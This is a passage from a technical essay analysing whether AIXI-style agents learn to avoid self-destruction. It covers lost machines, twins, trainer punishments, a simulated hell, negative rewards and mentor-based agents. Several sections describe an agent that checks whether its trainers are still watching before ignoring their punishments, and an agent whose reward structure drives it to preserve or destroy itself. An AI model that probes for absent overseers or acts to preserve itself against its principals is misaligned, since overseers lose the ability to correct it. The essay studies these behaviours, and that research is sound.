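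Suppose that there are five machines and two kinds of read-out rule. The viewpoint rule draws the scene at each site whether or not a camera is there, and the camera rule needs a working camera. If the viewpoint rule is 12 bits shorter, AIXI initially favours it by 4,096 to 1. (As before, the numbers are invented.)

A rockfall then crushes the first machine, and its part of the percept goes blank. The viewpoint rule predicted a picture of fallen rocks, so AIXI discards that rule. A patched version with an exception for the first site might be 20 bits longer than the original. That would make it 8 bits longer than the camera rule, so AIXI would favour the camera rule by 256 to 1. If every further loss requires another 20-bit exception, the patched rule is 68 bits longer than the camera rule after four losses.

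Another rival does better. It combines the camera rule with the claim that the pictures come back when the last machine breaks. This hypothesis predicted all of the first four losses, so they don't count against it. If the added claim takes 10 bits, the odds favor the camera rule by 1,024 to 1 both before the first loss and after the fourth.

So the losses leave AIXI with some doubt about the fifth machine, but they have eliminated the rules under which survival was the simpler prediction. "Destroyed means blank" covers the fifth machine without an exception, and the hypothesis that the fifth machine is special now needs the extra bits.

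Suppose each working machine adds 0.1 to AIXI's reward at every step. As the machines break, the reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This is much like Xia's countdown from 12 to 4, which Rob dismissed because a robot's record would never look so tidy. Keeping the last machine safe for a thousand steps is worth 100. Breaking it would be worth only 1000/1025, or about 1, even if any returning pictures came with the maximum reward of 1 per step, so AIXI will look after its last machine.

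A commenter called lmm doubted that AIXI would care. In lmm's example, AIXI might discover that destroying a certain building in New York blacks out its view of the city and stops its equipment there from moving, while the city otherwise carries on as normal. lmm couldn't see why expecting a blank input would lead AIXI to expect that its goals would suffer. AIXI might notice that its goals were easier to achieve in cities where the building still stood, but then it would be treating the building like any other helpful ally.

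itaibn0 replied that lmm had answered the question. If losing machines made no difference to the agent's goals, then even an agent that understood its place in the world would have no particular reason to protect them. itaibn0 also thought that AIXI could tell its own machines from allies, because it has fine control over what they do. An ally that always told it the truth and carried out every request would deserve the same protection as one of its own machines.

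This seems a good answer for an agent that cares only about reward, provided that the reward really does fall as the machines break. But if the trainers send a flat reward of 0.5 per step through a separate line, however many machines are working, AIXI will have seen four machines destroyed without losing any reward. It might reasonably expect the same when the fifth is destroyed. AIXI can learn from the earlier losses to be wary of floods and anvils that it has never met, as long as it can predict that they would wreck a machine, but how much it values that machine will depend on how much reward it lost when the others were destroyed.

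Something also has to supply the blanks. A commenter called KnaveOfAllTrades noted that AIXI's definition doesn't specify what happens when the machine stops working, just as an operating system may not specify the signals a computer sends when someone removes a device. In itaibn0's arrangement, the surviving machines presumably fill in the blank for a broken one. When the last machine breaks, none is left to do this, so the percepts stop. AIXI would have expected five blanks and a reward of 0. That prediction is wrong, but by the theorem of Martin and colleagues it gives the same value as the right one.

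itaibn0 claimed only that AIXI could handle this kind of destruction. The example assumes that the communication lines stay intact, because cutting them would split the agent into several agents, and itaibn0 left open whether AIXI would be sensible about its own cables.

### Learning from a twin

Most robots have only one body, but they could watch other robots break. Rob argues that this kind of evidence would help a human much more than it would help AIXI. A human who sees others die or suffer brain damage can draw conclusions about a class of similar minds that includes their own, but AIXI doesn't count itself as a member of any such class.

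When a commenter called matheist asked about this passage, cromulented replied that a twin wouldn't cure AIXI of its belief in immortality. If twin B dies, A keeps receiving input of the same general kind as before. cromulented added that AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, can't fully model itself or a twin, because a full model of AIXItl doesn't fit among the programs it considers.

matheist then strengthened the proposal. Put several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, and give each one a jack through which it can read the observations and rewards of the others. After perhaps years of this, the shortest program that explains both the other machines and an agent's own percepts might be one that computes them all in the same way. Then drop an anvil on one of the machines and let the rest plug into it. They read garbage, and each can infer that an anvil would do the same to its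 own percepts.

The jacks matter because they put the twins' percepts into the data. Without jacks, a program has to predict only how the twins look from the outside, and it needs a read-out rule only for the agent's own percepts. If a camera rule takes 60 bits and a viewpoint rule takes 40, AIXItl then favours the viewpoint rule by about a million to one, because it is 20 bits shorter.

With jacks, the program must also predict what the twins perceive. The anvil has shown that a viewpoint rule gets this wrong, so the program needs the 60-bit camera rule in any case. Applying that rule to the agent's own camera as well might take 3 more bits, while adding a separate viewpoint rule would take 40. Using the camera rule for every camera now makes the program 37 bits shorter, which favors it by about 137 billion to one.

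cromulented is right that A's input never ends, but this doesn't seem a strong objection to matheist's proposal, because A is predicting its own case from a rule that it needed for the others. The point about size also matters less than it appears to. A program can model a twin's camera and cables without modelling all of its reasoning, and can treat its choices as partly random. This makes the twin harder to predict, but equally so for every hypothesis about what A will perceive after an anvil. There are also versions of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter describe, that use a device called a reflective oracle to put the agent at the same level of computability as its own hypotheses, so a twin would no longer be out of reach.

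A bigger practical problem is the reward that the jack reports. matheist assumed that garbage would be unwelcome, but a shorted line might read as all 1s, which AIXItl could interpret as the highest possible reward. It would then have strong evidence that anvils lead to high reward. The builders would need to make sure that a dead line reads 0.

Even without jacks, AIXI can combine two lessons to predict that its picture will go black if it falls, though it has never fallen. It can see that falls smash other robots' cameras, and it can learn from having its own camera unplugged that a camera that isn't working gives a black picture.

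### Watching itself

Hutter apparently thinks that AIXI can form a model of itself without twins or special training. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth reported discussing the anvil problem with Hutter, who, in Wyeth's rough summary, thinks it won't matter in practice. AIXI would observe itself through its camera, much as you can see your hand holding the pen and read the words when you write on paper.

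AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so they don't have to explain why it chose one word over another, but they do have to predict the marks that appear on the page. A program that models an arm, a hand and a pen can predict thousands of marks from the actions, and it is much shorter than a list of those marks. The same program predicts that no marks will appear if a rock has crushed the arm. In Wyeth's summary, the one exception is that AIXI may not form a model of the part that produces and stores its action bits.

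A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Nate Soares, made a similar point by imagining an AIXI that already understood physics and happened to be near a mirror. It would come up with a false account of the unit that does its induction, because no program can match that unit. But it could learn how its camera and its actuators (the parts that turn its decisions into movement) work, because they follow computable physics.

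The commenter argued that this was enough, because AIXI can learn that all its decisions take effect through an actuator and can therefore predict that they will have no effect once the actuator is destroyed. Another participant objected that AIXI would still be considering what decisions to make after its body is destroyed, which most humans know they won't be doing.

The objection is correct, but if no action has any effect, AIXI gains nothing by being able to choose between them. Its decision about the anvil then depends on the reward it expects while paralysed. If it expects the camera to go black and the reward to fall to 0, it will avoid the anvil. If the camera and the reward line have their own battery, and the trainers have always rewarded it for sitting still, it might expect to sit under the anvil and be rewarded indefinitely.

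### Punishment near the edge

Unlike the lessons so far, Xia's first suggestion doesn't require AIXI to work out what destruction would do to its percepts. She cites Hutter's idea of a human trainer who watches AIXI and presses a reward button when it does well. The trainer could lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, or raise it as AIXI moves away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI will avoid anything it expects no reward from, and Xia sees no need for it to understand that the thing is death.

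One of Rob's three objections in *The Problem with AIXI* is that AIXI would learn what its programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. AIXI predicts when someone will press the button. If it meets an exotic danger that the programmers wouldn't recognise, it may correctly predict that nobody will press the button, and so carry on.

Rob also objects that the punishments are small and brief, while AIXI may suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. Suppose the robot plans a thousand steps ahead and gets a reward of 0.5 per step at the top. It thinks there is a 60% chance of getting 1 per step at the bottom and a 40% chance of still getting 0.5. Jumping is then worth about 800 and staying is worth 500. If the trainers set the reward to 0 for ten steps whenever the robot visits the edge, jumping is still worth 792. Staying becomes the better choice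 only if the punishment lasts more than 375 steps, or more than 500 if the robot is certain of getting 1 per step at the bottom.

Xia first suggests punishments that grow without limit towards the edge. Rob points out that infinite punishments would let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate AIXI's decisions, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Xia then settles for punishments whose increasing pattern leads AIXI to expect a very large one at the end.

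This should work quite well on a Solomonoff inductor. Suppose the robot loses its reward for 1 step when it comes within ten metres of the edge, for 2 steps at nine metres, for 4 at eight, and so on, doubling each time. By five metres it has lost 63 steps of reward in total. The simplest continuation of this pattern is a punishment of 1,024 steps at the edge, which is longer than the robot's planning horizon, and the robot has learned to expect this without going closer than five metres. Rob grants that a large enough punishment might keep AIXI off the cliff, but he warns that avoiding it could come to dominate everything AIXI does. He also finds it odd to rely on tricking an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that wouldn't happen.

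His last objection is that AIXI might work out that the trainers are causing the punishment. It could notice that their hands move towards the button whenever it is about to lose reward. As long as the trainers are always there, "the edge causes punishment" and "the trainers cause punishment" fit the record equally well. Once they leave, AIXI can test the difference by walking to the ten-metre mark, where it expects to lose at most one step of reward. If nothing happens, the whole sequence of punishments stops deterring it, including the loss of 1,024 steps of reward at the edge. Because the early punishments are mild, AIXI loses little reward during training, but it also risks little by checking whether anyone is still watching.

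One remedy is to build the punishment into the robot. A commenter called Peterdjones compared it to pain, which is imperfect but trains most humans to avoid suicidally stupid acts. A sensor that lowers the reward after a hard landing doesn't need a trainer to be present or to judge the fall. From a series of small drops, the robot could learn that higher falls lower the reward more, and extrapolate to the cliff.

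Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving or drinking too much. He thought an AI like AIXI would need a lot of improvised supervision and punishment, much as young children depend on adults and evolved instincts. Pain can teach the robot only about dangers that resemble something that has already hurt it. The robot could extrapolate from a short drop to a long one, but it would get no warning if water seeped towards its computer without causing pain.

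### A simulated hell

Xia's more drastic idea is to put AIXI in a simulation of hell when it is first created. AIXI would remember awful experiences from before it had a body, and might conclude that it would return to them if it lost its body. It would then behave like an agent that fears annihilation.

If this worked, it would extend to new dangers better than any of the punishments, because the robot would avoid whatever it expected to destroy its body, including things its trainers never thought of. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also uses a hell to control AIXI, but it puts the hell into the reference machine, where evidence from an obedient life can't reduce the hell's weight. Xia puts the hell into AIXI's memories, and AIXI will look for the best explanation of those memories.

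One short explanation of the early memories is "Without a body, there is hell", which also applies to the future. Another explanation is that some people ran a simulation for a while and then stopped. This may seem long to a newly created agent, but AIXI will later need to model people, computers and simulations for other reasons. It might then take only a few more bits to add that the people once used a computer to frighten a robot. AIXI can also collect evidence for this explanation without risking its life, for example by finding the old equipment.

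Rob makes much the same argument. He doubts that the false belief in a hell would leave AIXI's other beliefs intact, because the simplest laws of physics that include a hell may differ from ordinary physics in many unexpected ways. Xia says that AIXI will test any such errors and discard them. Rob replies that the hell has to be so frightening that AIXI never tests it, and that this fear may also keep AIXI from harmless activities. If it doesn't, AIXI's ordinary tests may lead it to conclude that its trainers once put it in a hell chamber, which has nothing to do with what happens after an anvil lands on it.

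### Bringing up AIXI

The anonymous researcher who discussed the swapped arms was more optimistic about teachers, and compared training AIXI to bringing up a child. Adults punish children for trying dangerous things, sometimes deceive them, and gradually show them how to do some of those things safely. The researcher thought AIXI might even be easier to control than a teenager, because it explores no more than is rational. A variant that explored more because it acted on optimistic hypotheses would be much harder to control, and a pessimistic one might be very easy, though someone would have to push it to act.

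Besides punishing children, parents protect them from their own mistakes. Bensinger had argued that there must be a better design than AIXI, since humans don't drop anvils on their heads. Cyan replied that that kind of mistake would have killed or maimed his own children long ago if their parents hadn't taken precautions and watched them. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* similarly suggested giving an AIXI-like agent a guardian to keep it from harming itself until it had learned enough.

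A guardian gives the robot time to learn the other lessons, but it also affects what the robot learns. If a net catches the robot every time it steps off the cliff, AIXI gathers evidence that stepping off is harmless. It needs to see the net, and preferably what happens to a rock that misses it. Otherwise a solid invisible floor may be a shorter explanation than a net, and the robot will be in most danger when the guardian removes the net.

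The researcher expected that a teacher might be able to control AIXI until it settled on a model of the world that fit everything it had observed, even if that model was wrong about actions AIXI never took.

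## If it expects death, will it avoid it?

Suppose the robot has learned to expect that a fall would end its percepts. Whether it avoids the edge then depends on how it values that ending. AIXI's formula assigns it a value of 0, so the robot has good reason to stay if life brings positive rewards and to jump if life brings negative ones.

### An agent that already knows

Martin and colleagues prove both results for AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment μ and so has nothing to learn. The value of an action is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the probability of receiving it. If an action is certain to end the agent's percepts, all of those probabilities are 0, so its value is 0. Martin and colleagues also assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

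If no reward is negative, the value of this other action must be above 0, so AIμ will not choose certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, any action that might bring another percept has a value below 0, so AIμ chooses a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change an agent's choices if all its plans last equally long, but it can if some plans end in early death. If the robot plans a thousand steps ahead and earns 0.5 per step, surviving all thousand steps is worth 500 and dying after ten is worth 5. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the first value by 1,000 and the second by only 10. They become −500 and −5, so the robot now does better by dying early.

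Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards controls the agent's drive to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, since the agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way, and nobody would have to specify a trigger in advance. They concede that a suicidal agent is dangerous and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard.

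Theorem 7 covers only deaths that are certain and immediate. Even when rewards are positive, AIμ will accept a 40% risk of dying to raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. AIXI also has to estimate the true environment, which AIμ already knows.

### What the jump has to promise

Let q be the probability AIXI assigns to its life continuing after the jump, which depends on the lengths of its hypotheses. Let S be the value of staying, and W the value it expects after the jump if it survives. Values are averages per step, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. If death is worth 0, then

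value of jumping = q × W + (1 − q) × 0,

and AIXI jumps only if q × W is greater than S.

In case B of the earlier invented example, continuing was the simplest hypothesis by a few bits and q was about 0.89. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and staying is worth 0.5 per step, the robot will jump only if it expects surviving the jump to bring more than 0.5/0.89, or about 0.56, per step. It will therefore stay if it expects to climb back up and carry on as before. But an 11% chance of death is weak protection, because the robot will jump if it expects 0.6 per step on the beach.

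No prize is large enough if q is smaller than S, because W can't be more than 1. When staying is worth 0.5, this happens as soon as AIXI considers death more likely than survival. When case B had sixteen blank programs instead of one, q fell to about 48%. The jump would then have to yield 1.03 per step, which is above the maximum of 1. So the robot can refuse every prize without being nearly certain that jumping would kill it.

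Under this rule, the robot's choice also depends heavily on how much its present life is worth. If staying is worth only 0.1, a robot with q = 0.89 will jump for anything worth more than 0.11.

### The same beliefs with different rewards

If we subtract 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0 and staying is worth −0.5. With q still at 0.89, the robot jumps if it expects more than −0.56 after surviving. It will now jump if it expects to climb back up and carry on at −0.5, because jumping is then worth 0.89 × −0.5, or about −0.45. It will even jump if it expects life on the beach to be slightly worse than life on the cliff.

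If q is below 0.5, the robot jumps whatever it expects to find. Even the worst possible life, at −1 per step, is weighted by q, so jumping is worth more than −0.5. The same belief that kept the robot from jumping for any reward now makes it jump every time, and perhaps only a firm belief in its own survival could keep it on the cliff.

If the trainers punish the robot near the edge by withholding positive rewards, death remains the worst outcome. If they use negative rewards for long enough, the robot's expected future reward may fall below 0, and a robot that understands death will then prefer to die.

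A fault in the reward signal can have a similar effect without any negative rewards. If, under the blank hypothesis, the camera goes black but the reward register sticks at 1, AIXI expects the best possible reward forever, although it will never see or do anything again. In case B, the stopping and blank hypotheses each had a probability of about 5.6%, so the chance of a stuck register exactly offsets the chance of stopping, and the robot jumps for any reward above 0.5. In case A, stopping had a probability of 20% and blank percepts had 80%, so jumping is worth at least 0.8 and the robot always jumps.

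| Rewards and death | Case B (11% chance of death) | Case A (death almost certain) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from 0 to 1, death worth 0 | Jumps if W is above 0.56 | Never jumps |
| Rewards from −1 to 0, death worth 0 | Jumps if W is above −0.56 | Always jumps |
| Rewards from 0 to 1, blank percepts with reward stuck at 1 | Jumps if W is above 0.50 | Always jumps |

In case A, the robot's choice depends on how AIXI divides the 80% between the values the register could be stuck at. If half goes to a register stuck at 0 and half to one stuck at 1, jumping is worth 0.4 and the robot stays. The robot would jump if more than five eighths of the 80% went to the register stuck at 1.

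The reversal with negative rewards depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. If it instead represents ignorance, as in Wyeth and Hutter's reading, a pessimistic agent would assign it the lowest reward, here −1. Subtracting 1 from every reward then lowers the value of every plan equally, so the agent's choices don't change. This doesn't help with a stuck register, because the blank hypothesis predicts a percept at every step and leaves no probability missing.

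Wyeth and Hutter also show that negative rewards can make the value harder to compute. If no reward is negative, a computer can approximate the value from below, because each continuation it finds can only add to the total. If rewards are negative, each continuation lowers the total, so an unfinished calculation makes an action look too good, because continuations the computer has not yet found are counted as death.

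### Would AIXI jump just to see what happens?

AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward, although Yudkowsky's phrase suggests idle curiosity. The jump rule already includes that gain, because W is calculated on the assumption that the robot will make the best use of what it finds at the bottom.

In the first version of the cliff example, the robot couldn't die and a failed jump lost it two steps' reward, so a 0.2% chance of a prize of 1 per step was enough to justify jumping. If q is 0.89, the chance of finding the prize if the robot survives has to be about one in eight. A modest chance of death raises the required probability about sixtyfold, so the jump that Rob calls prudent in *The Problem with AIXI* is prudent only if a prize is fairly likely.

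AIXI may stop experimenting even when nothing dangerous can happen. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a simplified version of AIXI has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it stays at 0 forever. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

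At the start there is a 25% chance that the uncertain action already pays 1. If it doesn't, trying it once lowers the value of the agent's future from 0.5 to 0.45. Trying it is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which beats 0.5. Now suppose that the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent never tries again, even if the action would have started paying 1 at step 101.

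The loss of a single step's reward is enough to make this agent give up. A robot that assigns death a substantial probability has a much stronger reason to avoid the cliff. But that probability has to come from its prior, and a robot that thinks the fall is harmless may find the experiment worthwhile.

### Agents that have to try everything

The idea of an agent destroying itself out of curiosity fits some agents related to AIXI better than AIXI itself. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its behaviour eventually approaches the best still possible from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet this condition because no other behaviour would do better there.

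Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent must "try everything". If a situation keeps recurring and the agent can recognise it, the agent will follow each computable course of action in that situation infinitely often. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

Suppose an agent has pressed a button nine times and decided never to press it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give it a reward of 1 forever after the tenth press. The agent would never collect that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. The same argument applies to a hundredth press or a millionth, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop pressing the button for good.

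Suppose, then, that a robot keeps returning to the cliff, and that some course of action there has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 1% after about 460 attempts and tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will almost surely be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses any reliable opportunity to destroy itself, for example because someone bolts it to the ground. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to approach the best value on average over time.

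This result does not apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI weights the hypothesis that a reward follows the tenth press by its length, and can judge it too improbable to test. An asymptotically optimal agent has to allow for the same hypothesis however improbable it is, so the possibility of a heaven forces it to keep experimenting. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior had the opposite effect on AIXI, using a hell to keep it from experimenting.

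Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. They consider AIXI's willingness to give up exploring reasonable for the same reason. AIXI may miss a real prize at the bottom of the cliff, but that seems acceptable.

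### Leaving the exploring to someone else

An agent can also avoid fatal experiments by letting somebody else choose which experiments to run. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which has a mentor who can choose actions for it. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does.

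Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands control to the mentor tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages. The mentor need not be an expert but should avoid fatal mistakes.

They tested a computable version of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

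This makes only the agent's exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may still destroy itself when acting on its own beliefs. For example, if it has never seen its mentor jump but is confident that there is a prize at the bottom, the same comparison of q × W with S could lead it to jump.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) change that comparison in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent takes its hypotheses in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then finds each behaviour's lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses and chooses the behaviour for which this is highest.

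In case B, the continuing hypothesis has a probability of 89% and the two fatal ones have 5.6% each. If β is 95%, the robot has to include all three. The worst case for jumping is then 0, so the robot stays, however large the prize is under the continuing hypothesis. If β is 80%, the robot needs only the continuing hypothesis. It then ignores death and jumps for any prize above 0.5, which makes it bolder than AIXI. A pessimist is cautious about the cliff only if β is high enough to include a fatal hypothesis.

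A strongly pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter also give their agent a mentor. The agent asks the mentor to act if the mentor's behavior looks sufficiently better than the agent's own plan for the worst case, or if that plan is worth 0. Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with a suitable class of hypotheses, a high enough β makes the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event as close to 0 as the designer likes. Otherwise, either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designer doesn't need to be able to define the event, so this could cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but the calculation is intractable.

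This kind of guarantee could keep the robot from jumping off the cliff even without an accurate belief about death. The robot doesn't jump because jumping would be unprecedented, and it relies on its mentor not to set a precedent. It may also avoid harmless things that the mentor never does.

### Is AIXI ignorant or biased?

V_V objected in the discussion of Bensinger's posts that the anvil problem has little to do with how AIXI represents itself. Any agent that learns by trial and error is in danger if it can't undo some of its acts. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from any mistake, but the real world isn't ergodic. V_V pointed out that people know cutting off a finger would be bad for them without having to try it, and thought that a robot would need similar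 innate knowledge. The anonymous researcher who compared AIXI to a child agreed that any learner, including a human, might fail to learn about the anvil in time.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents deal with this by making a child's surroundings nearly ergodic. The child may break an arm but not its neck, and meanwhile learns which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

Bensinger answered this line of argument in a reply to Peterdjones, who had said that designers should aim for an acceptable risk of self-harm rather than zero risk. Bensinger thought they should also ask why an agent makes its mistakes. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone. Bensinger claimed that AIXI would do it because of its prior, and that even unlimited representative data would not fix this.

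Bensinger described AIμ as an agent with no ignorance, since it knows the true environment. AIXI lacks that knowledge, but it is supposed to go wrong only when its data are inadequate. If its prior is also at fault, AIXI fails by its own standard. He added that it might be possible to eliminate bias, though nobody could ever eliminate ignorance completely.

This distinction is useful and compatible with V_V's objection. Irreversible acts are dangerous for every learner, but some may start with much worse estimates of q than others. To find out whether AIXI does, we would have to give it all the evidence it could safely collect, such as unplugged cameras, broken twins and rocks dropped from the cliff, and then check its estimate of q.

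We would also need to know what value of q was reasonable. We can't use AIμ's value, because AIμ knows whether the fall is fatal and no surviving learner can be sure of that. Bensinger's charge holds only if AIXI specifically overestimates its chance of survival. Some reference machines make it do so, but others make it overestimate the risk of death so much that it won't step off a kerb. Bensinger hasn't shown that ordinary reference machines have the first effect.

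V_V's comparison with humans also leaves out evolution, which gave us part of our fear of heights by favouring animals that kept away from edges. A species can adapt to fatal falls this way even though none of its members survives one to learn from it. AIXI has no ancestors, so its designer would have to put the equivalent of this inherited fear into its prior or its training.

People inherit a dislike of dying as well as an ability to predict it. Any dislike of dying in AIXI comes entirely from its rewards. If the rewards are negative, AIμ, which is neither ignorant nor biased, jumps off the cliff because it knows that the fall will kill it.

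## Does self-preservation require the agent to know that it is part of the world?

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes AIXI correctly, because they are all programs and no program can do what AIXI does. Shortly before he published *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger concluded that no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that it exists. If so, the robot can't learn that an anvil would destroy its own thinking. But it might still be able to predict everything about the anvil that matters to its decision.

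### Why AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses

The difficulty arises when AIXI chooses an action. A computer can approximate AIXI's mixture ξ from below. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, a Solomonoff mixture is therefore one of its own hypotheses. But AIXI also has to compare the values of different actions. Suppose a day's computing shows that staying is worth at least 0.48 and jumping at least 0.45. Another day might raise the bound for jumping to 0.49, and a third might put staying ahead again. The computer can't determine when the lead has changed for the last time, so it never establishes for certain what AIXI will do.

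AIXItl is computable, but it is too large to be among its own hypotheses. It considers programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision, and it needs roughly t × 2^l steps per decision itself. If l is 1,000, that is about 10^301 times the limit for the programs it considers. Bensinger notes that AIXItl is also longer than l bits. Raising the limits doesn't help, because AIXItl grows with them.

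Any agent inside the world it models has a similar problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that such an agent is smaller than its world and so can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. One of the anonymous AIXI researchers who wrote to Bensinger thought that people can't grasp every detail of their own minds either. People still avoid anvils, so an agent can't need a complete model of itself to do that.

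### Predicting what a crushed chip will do

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input. To predict the effect of an anvil, a program only has to model the chip that those actions pass through. The program sends AIXI's actions to the modelled arm while the modelled chip works, and sends nothing if an anvil crushes the chip.

You don't need to know how to do long division to predict that a crushed calculator won't display an answer. For AIXI, a crushed chip is much easier to predict than an intact one, because the crushed chip does nothing, while no program can work out everything the intact chip would do.

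So a model of the chip is enough if the robot cares only about reward. Even if the robot never concludes that its thinking happens in the chip, it can expect the chip's destruction to end its reward. How strongly it expects this depends on the lengths of the programs and on what it has seen happen to chips.

According to Wyeth, another reason Hutter doesn't worry about anvils is that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. One commenter replied that those people also felt pain, which gave them a strong instinct to protect their bodies. Another pointed out that people who can't feel pain do the equivalent of dropping anvils on their heads, such as jumping off roofs to impress their friends or walking on an injured foot until it turns septic.

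These examples partly support Hutter, since a false theory of the mind needn't be fatal if something else makes the person who holds it careful. They also suggest that knowing you are part of the world isn't enough for self-preservation, since people who can't feel pain presumably know that they have bodies and that bodies can break, and some of them still jump off roofs.

### Tampering with decisions

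An anvil may stop the robot from making decisions, but an electrode or a software fault might only change the decisions it makes. AIXI plans as if it will make the best choice at every later step, so it seems unable to predict that it will choose badly.

The anonymous researcher who discussed the swapped arms said that any computable change in the robot's actions or sensors likewise just puts the agent in a different environment. If the change isn't computable, AIXI can't understand it, but neither could any computable agent.

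Wyeth gives a version of this reply that deals directly with tampering. He notes that AIXI's definition doesn't settle how it should treat past actions that it would not have chosen. One option is to accept them as its own. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes. If an electrode made the robot's arm go left when AIXI would have chosen right, AIXI would record that the action was "left" and the arm went left, and notice nothing odd.

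AIXI could instead recalculate what it would have done at each past step and treat that as its action. The recorded action is then "right", even though the arm went left. AIXI can now learn that electrodes interfere with its control of the arm.

Suppose a rule f turns intended actions into performed ones, perhaps at random. We can define a new environment, μ_f, that includes the tampering:

μ_f(percepts | intended actions) = Σ μ(percepts | performed actions) × f(performed actions | intended actions),

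where the sum covers every possible sequence of performed actions. (The rule f may also depend on earlier percepts.) Wyeth proves that the recalculating agent, with f corrupting its actions in μ, receives each sequence of percepts with exactly the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f. The two agents therefore have the same expected reward.

For example, suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1, the right lever gives 0, and an electrode makes the arm pull the wrong lever 30% of the time. In μ_f, choosing left is worth 0.7 and choosing right is worth 0.3. If the electrode instead reverses 90% of the choices, choosing left is worth 0.1 and choosing right is worth 0.9, and an agent that has learned this will choose right so that the arm pulls the left lever.

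If an anvil fell on AIXI's hardware, f might make the arm hang still forever, whatever action AIXI chose. Wyeth argues that if engineers first tamper with the hardware in harmless ways, AIXI will give more weight to hypotheses in which the physics of the hardware determines f. Those hypotheses predict that an anvil would interfere permanently, possibly leaving the reward at 0 forever. The theorem shows only that tampering is no worse for the agent than an unfamiliar environment would be. AIXI can die in an unfamiliar environment, so the theorem doesn't prove this part of the argument. Wyeth also warns that a real machine would only approximate AIXI and might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering.

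A commenter noted that AIXI will find it harder to predict the effects of improvements to its thinking than the effects of damage. It can learn that it makes worse choices on a smaller computer, but it can't work out what a much cleverer version of itself would do. Wyeth agreed that improvements may be harder to understand. This might stop AIXI from upgrading itself, but it wouldn't give AIXI any more reason to drop an anvil on itself.

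### Losing its memory

Altered memories are harder to treat as an unfamiliar environment. Suppose the robot knows a four-digit code that opens a charging station, but a magnet on the way there will erase the code from its memory. AIXI's formula selects the best action after each complete history, so the robot plans to walk past the magnet and enter the right code. Once the code is erased, the robot will have to guess, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

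No program can describe this exactly, because it would have to compute what AIXI does with an altered record. A cruder program could predict that, after a trip past the magnet, the station stays shut whatever code AIXI enters. This prediction is wrong about the station but gives nearly the right value for the trip. AIXI can thus model the loss of its memory as a lock that won't open. It may have trouble learning this model because, as Rob pointed out, the tampering can also erase the evidence AIXI would learn from.

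V_V's programs, which hand control to a subroutine in the modelled world, represent the loss more accurately. If the subroutine reads its memory from a modelled disk that the magnet has erased, it won't have the code, and if an anvil has crushed its processor, it won't do anything.

These programs need extra bits to specify when the subroutine takes over. If it takes over too early and chooses differently from AIXI, the program will mispredict what the robot's arm does and AIXI will discard it. Picking out one particular step in a million takes about 20 bits, so a program that gives the number of the step starts with roughly a millionth of the prior weight of a competing program in which the subroutine never takes over. A program in which an event such as damage to the chip triggers the change might be much shorter.

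### Goals that outlast the robot

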